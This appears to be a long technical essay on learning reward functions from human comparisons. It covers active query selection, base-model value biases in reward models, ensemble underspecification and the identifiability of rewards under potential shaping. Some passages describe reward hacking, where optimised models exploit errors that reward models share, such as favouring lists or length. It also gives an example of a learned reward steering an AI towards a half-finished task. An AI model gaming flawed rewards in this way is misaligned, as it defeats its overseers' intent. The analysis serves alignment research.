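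All three alternatives did much better than the offline algorithm, and the information-directed one did best. The offline algorithm needed more than 200,000 comparisons to reach the win rate that the information-directed algorithm had at 20,000. Both used the same rater, prompts and starting model, so the offline algorithm's slowdown came from how it asked questions and used the answers, not from any gap in the rater's values. A developer who had seen only the offline curve might have wrongly concluded that more feedback from the rater would add little.

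Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm with 1 million comparisons would match offline training with 1 billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^−b

to the win rates of each algorithm, where n is the number of comparisons, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The offline data stop at 200,000 comparisons, so reading that curve at 1 billion extends it by a factor of 5,000.

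The formula also assumes that both win rates will approach 100%, so it cannot predict a plateau. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate can approach 100% only if the trained model's reward advantage keeps growing. Here it would have to grow roughly in proportion to log n, which is faster than the √log M law of the previous section. The tenfold gain was measured, but I would put little weight on the thousandfold one until someone has collected far more data.

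### How much of the gain came from the questions

The information-directed algorithm differs from the offline one in more than its choice of questions. It works with responses from the current model, trains continuously and uses the affirmative nudge. It also trains the language model on the best- and worst-scoring of its sixteen responses, whereas the offline algorithm uses random pairs. Comparing it with the online algorithm is a fairer test of question choice, because the online algorithm shares all these features but shows the rater a random pair. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and question choice each brought enormous gains, but they give a number only for the two combined.

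Theory gives some reason to suspect that question choice accounts for the smaller part. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people answer almost at random when a case is close to their own threshold. Locating the threshold twice as precisely therefore takes about four times as many answers, even if every question is perfectly placed. Random questions scale the same way, so choosing questions reduces the number of answers needed by a constant factor rather than exponentially.

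In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) worked out this factor for logistic regression, a simple model with the same formula for noise. Uncertainty sampling selects the cases where the model's prediction is closest to 50%. With a lot of data and some symmetry assumptions, it reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of between 1/(4e) and 1/(2e), where e is the error rate of the best possible predictor. In their tests on 21 real datasets, the reduction was largest where the error rate was lowest.

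For OpenAI's contractors in the first section, a perfect reward model would be wrong between 16% and 27% of the time, depending on how their disagreements were spread. The formula then gives a factor between 0.9 and 3.1. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models found gains of 2 to 5 times. Their simulated rater was noisy too, so a tenfold gain from choosing questions alone would be surprising. But the formula assumes a fixed pool of questions, whereas in their experiment the pool improved along with the model.

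An earlier experiment by members of the same team comes closer to isolating the effect of the questions. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) updated only the reward model and left the language model fixed. Their best method drew two reward functions at random from those still plausible and compared the top-scoring response under each. It reached high performance with far fewer questions than less careful methods.

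The main evidence on the other side comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. Choosing the comparisons did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The clearest benefit was stability. When a model with 2 billion parameters learned to avoid harmful responses, random selection sometimes badly damaged its general abilities, and choosing the comparisons mostly prevented this.

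This result is limited evidence about Asghari and colleagues' method. Oh and colleagues tested one selection rule, which first picks the prompts where the model's responses vary most and then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. A large predicted difference means that the model is already confident about the answer. Asghari and colleagues' rule would often skip such a pair, because it selects pairs for which plausible reward functions predict different answers. Oh and colleagues' experiments still show that a rule for choosing questions can use a lot of resources without helping, and that random pairs are a serious baseline.

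All the gains in Asghari and colleagues' experiment also depend on a rater with a single, consistent reward function. Real raters may want different things. If they split evenly over a pair, the heads should all learn to predict 50%, and the algorithm would stop selecting that pair, treating the disagreement as noise. The same simulated rater also judged the final responses, so the win rates could not reveal any bias the rater had picked up from its own training. The results would be difficult to check independently because the prompts are internal and Asghari and colleagues chose not to publish enough detail to reproduce the experiment.

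### When even the best question is worth little

Exponential savings can be impossible even without noise. Suppose people want the plain reply for 999 out of 1,000 drugs and the cautious reply for one, and the developer doesn't know which. Each question about a drug will probably rule out only that drug. It provides about 0.011 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a well-placed question about the threshold. The developer should expect to need about 500 questions, regardless of the order in which they ask them.

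Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, proved that this is a general problem. If each possible exception covers a share ε of the questions and the exceptions do not overlap, finding the right one takes on the order of 1/ε answers, however the developer chooses the questions. For a threshold, log(1/ε) answers are enough. Some problems lie between the two. If the cautious reply is better over one continuous quarter of the risk scale, the developer needs about four random questions to find a point inside that range, and can then locate both ends by repeated halving.

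The disagreement coefficient measures which kind of problem a developer has. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines it as

θ(ε) = the largest value, over all r > ε, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

Here h* is the correct rule, and B(h*, r) is the set of rules that differ from it on at most a share r of questions. DIS is the set of questions on which at least two of those rules disagree, and P is the share of all questions in that set. If the correct rule is a threshold in the middle of the scale, the rules within r of it disagree only in a band of width 2r around it, so the coefficient is 2. As the developer gets closer to the correct rule, the questions worth asking shrink to a small region.

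Now suppose the plain reply is right for all 1,000 drugs. Each rule with a single exception differs from the correct rule on only 0.1% of questions, but for every drug, one of these rules gives a different answer. The coefficient is therefore about 1,000, and the developer can't narrow the search. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses the same coefficient to describe how hard it is to learn a reward function. For a model that must do well on several kinds of data at once, *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) notes that when the coefficient is large, an algorithm that chooses its questions may need more answers than one that doesn't.

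*The true sample complexity of active learning* shows that choosing which questions to ask often does help in the limit, even in problems where the usual analysis rules this out. The results differ partly because a developer can have the right rule without knowing that it is right. If there are no exceptions, a developer who assumes that the plain reply is always right until an answer shows otherwise has the correct rule from the start, but would have to ask about all 1,000 drugs to be sure. The larger number is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether it is safe to stop.

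A different kind of question can restore the exponential saving. Suppose the developer asks people to compare two whole policies, one cautious about drugs 1 to 500 and the other about drugs 501 to 1,000. People will prefer the policy that is cautious about the dangerous drug, so each answer halves the list and ten answers are enough to find the drug. Dasgupta gives a geometric example of the same effect, in which a few questions from a second source make the problem easy. But if such questions are rare, the developer has to search a very large pool to find them.

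For each prompt it is given, Asghari and colleagues' algorithm chooses among only sixteen responses from the current model, so it will almost never ask about a response that the model rarely writes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a few unlucky comparisons can make a model stop producing a type of response before anyone has learned whether it was good. Their method records how the responses in past comparisons differed, and gives the model a bonus for producing responses that differ in other ways. They report consistent improvements over methods without this record. How responses are generated can matter even without such a bonus. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, built comparisons from responses that branch off from shared openings, and the resulting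 models won 65% of the time on average against models trained on independently written responses.

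## The same feedback given to different base models

A reward model starts from a base model that has learned from a vast amount of text before it sees any comparisons. Researchers have tested reward models trained on the same comparisons and found that their scores depend on the base model, in one case even after more than 630,000 comparisons. If the comparisons were enough to determine what people want, the scores would be similar whichever base model was used.

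### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Two reward models may disagree on a question that nobody thought to test. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreements with a method called exhaustive token search. Every language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers took a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", attached each token in turn as the response, and recorded the reward model's score. The resulting ranking covers every one-token answer and doesn't depend on what any AI happened to write.

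An earlier search of this kind had found that two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, favored different words. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". To see whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues examined ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. From a psychologists' dictionary, they took agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). They had the models score these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

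On prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A reward model that just gave high scores to familiar words would have favoured the same words both times. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the higher group would be above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

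This difference is moderate. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. Communion words also outnumbered agency words for the Llama-based models, by an average of 3.67 to 2.33. A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. Words about authority, for example, ranked higher in the Llama-based models whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

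The ten models differ in size as well as base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They measured the probability that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assigned to each noun as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, even in the pretrained versions, before any training to follow instructions.

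They also worked out what reward function would turn one language model into the other. RLHF maximises reward minus a KL penalty, and the ideal result is a model with probabilities

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(βr(y))

where y is a response, r(y) is its reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) · log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) + constant

Any two language models imply a reward function. Christian and colleagues took Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, and gave more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to use. "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried. The gap generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger base model is unlikely to remove the difference.

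### Identical comparisons, different starting points

The cleanest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both with identical settings on the same 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public dataset. After every 1,000 updates, they saved a copy of each model and ranked the whole vocabulary again.

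The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. Over the whole run, the two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision". But the ranks of agency and communion words stabilised in both models about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed.

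The ranks stabilised after roughly 50,000 comparisons, at 16 per update. Only about 26,000 new comparisons remained before the runs began the second of their two passes through the data, so most of the flat stretch was repetition. The models were also still changing in other ways. In the Llama-based model, about one pair of tokens in eight swapped order between update 4,000 and the end. The stable ranks therefore don't show that the models had learned all they could from the comparisons.

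Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of Llama and Gemma models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and found that mitigating the difference between the two took roughly 100,000 comparisons. This figure comes from a handful of runs on one pair of small models, and the runs with more data also involved more training updates. Christian and colleagues warn that reducing inherited differences on many values at once may take more data.

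Results for other models suggest that 100,000 comparisons may not be enough to close the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Training on the Skywork data did not narrow its gap with the others and may have widened it. The gap was still open after about 100,000 comparisons from the second dataset. Another team had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed strikingly. That team had used a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues say the regulariser may have kept the gap open, so we can't use this pair to estimate how much data ordinary training would need.

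A separate experiment found a similar pattern in models after preference training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked models what someone should say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model put on being informative, on being kind, and on how the speaker comes across. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two feedback datasets with each of two algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of feedback affected both models, but their overall profiles did not converge. A partial exception was that, under one algorithm, the balance between informativeness and kindness that the speaker tries to project ended up about the same in all four runs. Each run lasted only one pass through the data, so longer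 training might have brought the models closer together.

The base model also affects how a reward model scores whole responses. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, and that this effect is separate from the effect of their training data.

### Why the starting point survives

A base model acts like a prior, meaning the probabilities a learner gives to the candidates before seeing any data. For two candidate reward functions A and B, each answer updates the odds like this:

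log odds after = log odds before + log [P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)]

Suppose people want the medical assistant from the first section to be cautious from risk level 700, but the base model favours a threshold of 300 by odds of 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that each relevant answer triples the odds in favour of 700. Seven such answers are enough to overturn the prior, since 3⁷ is 2,187. If only one comparison in 1,000 is relevant, getting those seven answers takes about 7,000 comparisons. The uncertainty is sample-reducible in both cases, which differ only in how long the developer must wait for enough feedback.

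Now suppose the base model favours deleting a clinic's records without asking, also by 1,000 to 1, and every comparison is between medical replies. Both candidates predict the same answers, so each comparison adds log 1, or zero, to the log odds, and the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a million comparisons. A second developer whose base model favoured asking first would end up just as confident of the opposite, with the same data and the same accuracy on new medical comparisons. The uncertainty about whether to ask first is mechanism-reducible.

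Neural networks do not calculate these odds, but a simple reward model shows the same effect. Suppose it scores a response y as w·φ(y), where φ(y) lists the response's features and w holds a weight for each. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, training on a comparison of A and B changes w by some multiple of φ(A) − φ(B). If both responses in every pair praise freedom equally, that entry of the difference is always zero, so the weight on praising freedom keeps its value from the base model. The result is less exact in real reward models, because their features also change during training, and learning about one subject can shift scores on another.

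Standard preference datasets seem to contain many pairs in which both responses express similar values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. These stances changed quickly while the models learned to imitate example responses, then changed little during training on two popular preference datasets. In most pairs in those datasets, the preferred and rejected responses took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. The stances that remained afterward came largely from the example responses, so pretraining is not the only source of the values a model has before preference training.

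To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of responses to 9,453 prompts, with one response supporting a position and the other opposing it. With DPO, training a Llama model to prefer the supportive responses raised its average probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Training it to prefer the opposing responses moved it only part of the way towards opposition. With PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, the probability of support barely changed in either case. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. A training procedure that keeps the AI close to where it started can therefore preserve inherited values even when the comparisons are informative, and collecting more comparisons would not address that problem.

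Preference training can change a model's values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows Olmo 3, a model whose training stages and data are all public, and finds that DPO noticeably changed how the model ranked 265 values. Imitating example responses had raised safety-related values in that ranking, and DPO lowered them again. The preference data were probably informative about safety, though in a direction the developers may not have intended.

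The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models appears to come mostly from a prior that data slowly outweighs, since the gap shrank as the data grew. The Qwen gap is harder to classify, because the comparisons may have contained almost nothing relevant to it, or 100,000 may have been too few.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Even base models with the same design and developer can lead to different reward functions. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. They changed only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

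On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size (3 billion parameters), they averaged 71.4% on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on comparisons of assistant replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses to the same prompt, their picks differed more than half the time. This was true at every size and on both tasks.

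Some of these disagreements must be harmless, because the two best responses can be nearly tied. Still, reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen responses significantly lower than reward models from the same run did, and larger models did not close this gap. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained an AI by reinforcement learning with one reward model, the reward models disagreed more about the AI's outputs. The comparisons had determined how to score ordinary responses, but they put much less constraint on scores for the unusual responses that optimisation finds.

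Researchers use the term underspecification for this problem, in which training reliably produces models that do well on familiar data but behave differently from one another on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, where even the choice of random seed could change how a model performed on stress tests. A developer who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell which of the 25 reward models to trust.

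### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble helps, because their separate mistakes partly cancel. At the largest size, Eisenstein and colleagues chose summaries using the average score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model scored these summaries higher than the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) had earlier used an ensemble to choose comparisons, without significant improvement. The ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors only weakly, perhaps because its members had the same base model.

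Using different pretraining seeds did not prevent mistakes that all the reward models shared. In the data on assistant replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the AI's replies were lists. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. The reward models in the ensemble all scored these changes as improvements, so comparing their scores did not reveal the mistakes.

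Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study such ensembles when the members come from independent runs of the same training process. They prove that as the ensemble grows, the quality of the resulting AI approaches what training on that process's average reward function would give, with the gap shrinking at a rate of 1/√n for n members. A large ensemble is therefore nearly as good as the true reward function when the average is correct. But if every run tends to overrate lists, the average does too, and adding members brings the AI closer to what training on that flawed average would produce.

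The size of the benefit depends on how correlated the errors are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error for J reward models as

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

where σ² is the variance of each one's error and ρ is the average correlation between two of them. With ρ = 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than half.

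Using models from different companies may not make the errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models' errors were more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different developers and had different designs. The models were answering factual questions, but developers build reward models from language models and would naturally choose accurate ones.

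A developer also cannot find a shared error by studying the scores more closely. Afrin and Shihab treat each score as the true quality of a response plus an error. Suppose every reward model mistakenly gives long answers one extra point. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the models judged length correctly, so no statistic calculated from the scores, including the disagreement between models, can separate the two cases. Young proves that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure and does not measure what is unknown.

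The developer needs an outside measure of quality or some further assumption to tell these cases apart. But any noise in an outside measure makes the reward models look as if they share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside measures with independent errors avoids this, and suggest combining sources that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge.

Researchers already know to test for some biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in certain positions. Adjusting the reward models' internal representations reduced the simpler biases with little labelled data and no loss of reward quality, but someone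 first had to identify each bias and label examples of it.

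## Rewards that no comparison of complete episodes can tell apart

Reward models built on Llama and Qwen still disagreed after about 100,000 shared comparisons, and nobody knew whether more comparisons would have made them agree. In small environments with known rules, researchers can answer such questions by assuming unlimited data and proving which reward functions still fit it.

The earliest results concern behaviour rather than comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from what someone does, usually on the assumption that they act to collect as much reward as they can. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that fit a given policy, meaning a rule for which action to take in each state. There are a great many of them. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability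 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for arriving at each state. P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π holds the corresponding probabilities under the actions that the policy picks. I is the identity matrix, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy collects from each state onwards. The policy is therefore optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to a higher total than the policy's action does.

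Each of these inequalities rules out some reward functions, as each answer did in the threshold example, and those that remain form a version space. The reward that is zero everywhere always remains. It makes the left-hand side zero for any policy, so anything the person does counts as optimal, and watching for longer cannot rule it out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. That gives the developer an answer, but the other rewards fit the data equally well.

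### When the ambiguity is harmless

A developer rarely needs to know the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise test for how much is enough. It treats a source of data as a function f, which takes the true reward function and returns everything the developer would observe with unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Reward functions that give the same output form a class, and even unlimited data can only reveal which class contains the true one.

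Now let g be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy in some environment. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Adding 100 to every score, as in the first section, passes this test when the AI only has to pick the best response. But the result depends on both the data source and the use, so data that is sufficient for one use can be dangerously incomplete for another.

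### Two rewards with the same totals

Suppose an AI can complete a task by going through state A or state B, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows two candidate reward functions. The finish reward is 0 for reaching A and 10 for going from A to the end. The arrival reward is 9 for reaching A and 0 afterwards.

| Step | Finish reward | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start→A | 0 | 9 |
| A→End | 10 | 0 |
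| Start→B | 1 | 1 |
| B→End | 5 | 5 |
| Whole episode through A | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Whole episode through B | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |

The discounted total for an episode is its return. Both rewards give the episode through A a return of 9 and the other episode a return of 5.5, so under the Bradley-Terry model people with either reward would choose the episode through A about 97% of the time. A million such comparisons would give a very precise estimate of that percentage but would not show which of the two rewards people have.

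The two rewards differ by potential shaping. This transformation assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential must be zero at any state where episodes end. In the example it is 10 at A and zero elsewhere. The step into A therefore gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the step out of A loses 10. Since the second step comes later, its loss counts for only 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two changes cancel. The same happens at every intermediate state of a longer episode. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the return changes by

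γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is zero for a complete episode because Φ is zero at the end. The second is the same for every episode with the same starting state, so it cancels when those episodes are compared. For any potential p at A, not just 10, a reward of 0.9p for reaching A and 10 − p for leaving it gives the same returns, so infinitely many rewards remain possible.

This ambiguity is harmless in the original task, since all these rewards favour the route through A. But suppose episodes now end at A, perhaps because someone stops the AI there. Under the finish reward, going to A earns 0 and going through B earns 5.5, so the AI should choose B. Under the arrival reward, A still earns 9, so the AI chooses A, as it would with any potential above about 6.1. If people's true reward is the finish reward, an AI that learned the arrival reward will head for a half-finished job, even though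 its training data was flawless and unlimited.

The two rewards differ in whether A is valuable in itself or only as a step towards the end. As long as every episode that reaches A continues to the end, comparisons of complete episodes give no evidence about which reward is right.

The two rewards recommend different routes only after certain changes. Researchers have known since the 1990s that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. If a new road led from A back to Start, for example, the two rewards would still recommend the same route, provided they also differed by the same potential on the new road. But the guarantee doesn't cover a potential of 10 at A once episodes can end there. It also assumes that the discount factor stays the same. In this example, the two rewards recommend different routes if the discount factor falls below 0.2, because the finish reward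 then favours the quick payment at B.

Comparing fragments of episodes would have separated the two rewards. If people saw only the first step of each route and judged it by the reward within that step, they would compare 0 with 1 under the finish reward and choose the step to A about 27% of the time. Under the arrival reward, they would compare 9 with 1 and choose it 99.97% of the time. A single answer in favour of B is therefore about 2,200 times as likely under the finish reward as under the arrival reward. Starting some episodes at A would also separate them, because the remaining step is worth 10 under the finish reward and 0 under the arrival reward, and people could compare it with a complete episode through B.

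### What unlimited data of each kind recovers

Skalse and colleagues prove results like this for many sources of data. The table describes five of these sources, assuming the data arise in the way the developer believes. The right-hand column shows whether the source always reveals the best policy for the environment the data came from.

| Source | What stays open | Best policy known? |
|---|---|---|
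| Optimal behaviour | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for steps that no episode can reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps and at least the overall scale; in some environments, everything except the order and sign of the rewards | Not always |
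| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | At least the same shaping, the overall scale and rewards for unreachable steps | Not always |

Optimal behaviour reveals little about how much better one option is than another. Someone who always goes through A might value the route through B at 8.9 or at minus a million. The result excludes the zero reward, but only by assuming that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Under a zero reward every action is optimal, so they would sometimes go through B.

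Noisy comparisons of fragments recover the most. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a reward of zero. If people choose the step with probability P, its reward must be

R = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P))

where β measures how closely people's choices follow the rewards. With β = 1, as in the Bradley-Terry formula of the first section, a step that people prefer to nothing 73% of the time has a reward of 1. Every possible step gets its own number in this way, and no potential is left free. This is a statement about what the data could contain in principle. In practice, it would be odd to ask a rater whether a clip is better than no clip, and developers usually compare clips of equal length.

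Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each leaves open something that the other settles. They add that, in a fixed environment, most sources seem to leave similar things open. In the example, a developer might add demonstrations from people who usually take the better route. How often they take it depends on the routes' values, 9 and 5.5, which are the same under both rewards, so the demonstrations would not help tell the rewards apart. They might still be an easy way to learn about other matters.

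### Why noisy answers can reveal more than noiseless ones

People who make mistakes can supply more information than people who never do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why. An AI can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with a 50% chance of a loss worth −10 and a 50% chance of a win. The developer doesn't know whether the win is worth 9 or 11. If it is worth 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and the AI should take it, but if it is worth 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and the AI should take the safe one.

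Raters who never err will rank winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Asking them again, however many times, reveals only this order, but the AI's decision depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

Bradley-Terry raters sometimes choose the wrong outcome, but less often when the difference in reward is larger. They choose the safe outcome over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. The error rate therefore measures the difference, and unlimited data would show whether a win is worth 9 or 11.

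The assumption of unlimited feedback matters a lot here, because a developer would need tens of thousands of answers to this one question to tell those two error rates apart. If people were much noisier, with β = 0.1, they would choose winning 71% of the time in one case and 75% in the other, and about a thousand answers would be enough. When a choice is almost always obvious, a developer can in theory learn how much better one option is, but only from a very large number of answers.

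The noise must also take the right form, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely heavily on its exact structure. If raters make mistakes 10% of the time whatever the stakes, they will choose winning 90% of the time for either value, and their mistakes will carry no information about size. Real people's mistakes may fit neither pattern, which is a further problem for inferring magnitudes from error rates.

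The developer can learn about magnitudes without relying on mistakes by asking people to compare the gamble itself with the safe outcome. One accurate answer settles whether the AI should take the gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between lotteries over episodes determine the reward function except for its scale, the potential shaping in the table and the rewards for unreachable steps. None of these affects which policy is best in the same environment.

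### What people look at when they judge a clip

The results for fragments assume that people judge each clip only by the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends before the crash, and another of a car that escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it contains less damage, but most of us would prefer the second.

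Their alternative model uses regret, the amount by which a clip's actions fall short of the best available ones. The regret of each step is the value of acting optimally from the current state, minus the value of taking the chosen action and then acting optimally. The probability of preferring a clip is a logistic function of how much lower its regret is than the other clip's. Clips with zero regret contain only optimal actions, so with unlimited comparisons the developer can identify every optimal action in every state and always recover the best policies, whether or not the preferences are noisy.

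Knox and colleagues tested both models on human preferences. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared clips of a delivery agent on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better policies. This evidence comes from one simple task with explicit rewards, though the car example suggests the pattern is broader.

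If people do judge clips by regret, comparing fragments helps less than it seemed to. In the example with two routes, going to A is the best first action under both rewards, so its regret is zero. Going to B has a regret of 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 under both. Raters would therefore choose the step to A 97% of the time under either reward, just as they did with whole episodes. This holds in general because potential shaping never changes how far an action falls short of the best one. It is consistent with the proof about regret, which guarantees the best policies only for the environment people were judging. A developer who wants to know whether A is valuable in itself has to get raters to ignore what normally comes next, which may take careful instructions.

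Models based on summed reward have problems even when people's preferences fit them perfectly. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal does best by hurrying. If 2 is added to every reward, the robot gains 1 point per step and does best by avoiding the goal forever. The two reward functions still predict the same preferences between any two clips of equal length, because the added points cancel. The constant that was harmless in the first section therefore matters when the AI can influence how long an episode lasts. In their grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed reward did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for this. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, have often made every task run for a fixed time. Comparing complete episodes of different lengths would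 also reveal the difference, since people who want the robot to hurry will prefer the shorter one.

Comparisons between one-step clips give no information about the discount factor, because discounting only affects rewards from the second step onwards. If the developer doesn't already know the discount factor, any value fits the data equally well, and different values can make different policies optimal.

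### Moving to an environment with different odds

Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result about using a reward function in a new environment. Behaviour depends on the average reward that an action brings, and there are many ways to divide an average among the possible results. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability and the true reward is 4 either way. A reward of 484 for X and −476 for Y has the same average, so it predicts the same behaviour. If the odds then shift to 60% for X and 40% for Y, the true average is still 4, but the rival reward averages

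0.6 × 484 + 0.4 × (−476) = 100

With −516 for X and 524 for Y instead, the average in the new environment would be −100.

The theorem generalises this to any true reward function and any two sets of transition probabilities, one for training and one for deployment. Whatever numbers we choose for the state-action pairs where the two sets differ, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its average rewards in deployment. The proof needs only two equations for each pair, one to preserve the average in training and one to set it in deployment. Both equations can hold at once because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

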